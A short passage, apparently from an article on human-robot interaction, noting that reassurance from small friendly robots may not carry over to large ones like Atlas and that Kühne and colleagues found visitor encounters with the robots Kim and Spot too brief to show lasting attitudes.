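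People reassured by meeting a small, friendly robot may not feel the same about one the size of Atlas, and the reassurance may not last. Kühne and colleagues stress that people's views develop over repeated encounters, as they get used to a robot or find out what it does badly. Visitors typically spent about five minutes with Kim and less than four with Spot, too little time to learn whether the novelty or the unease would wear off first.
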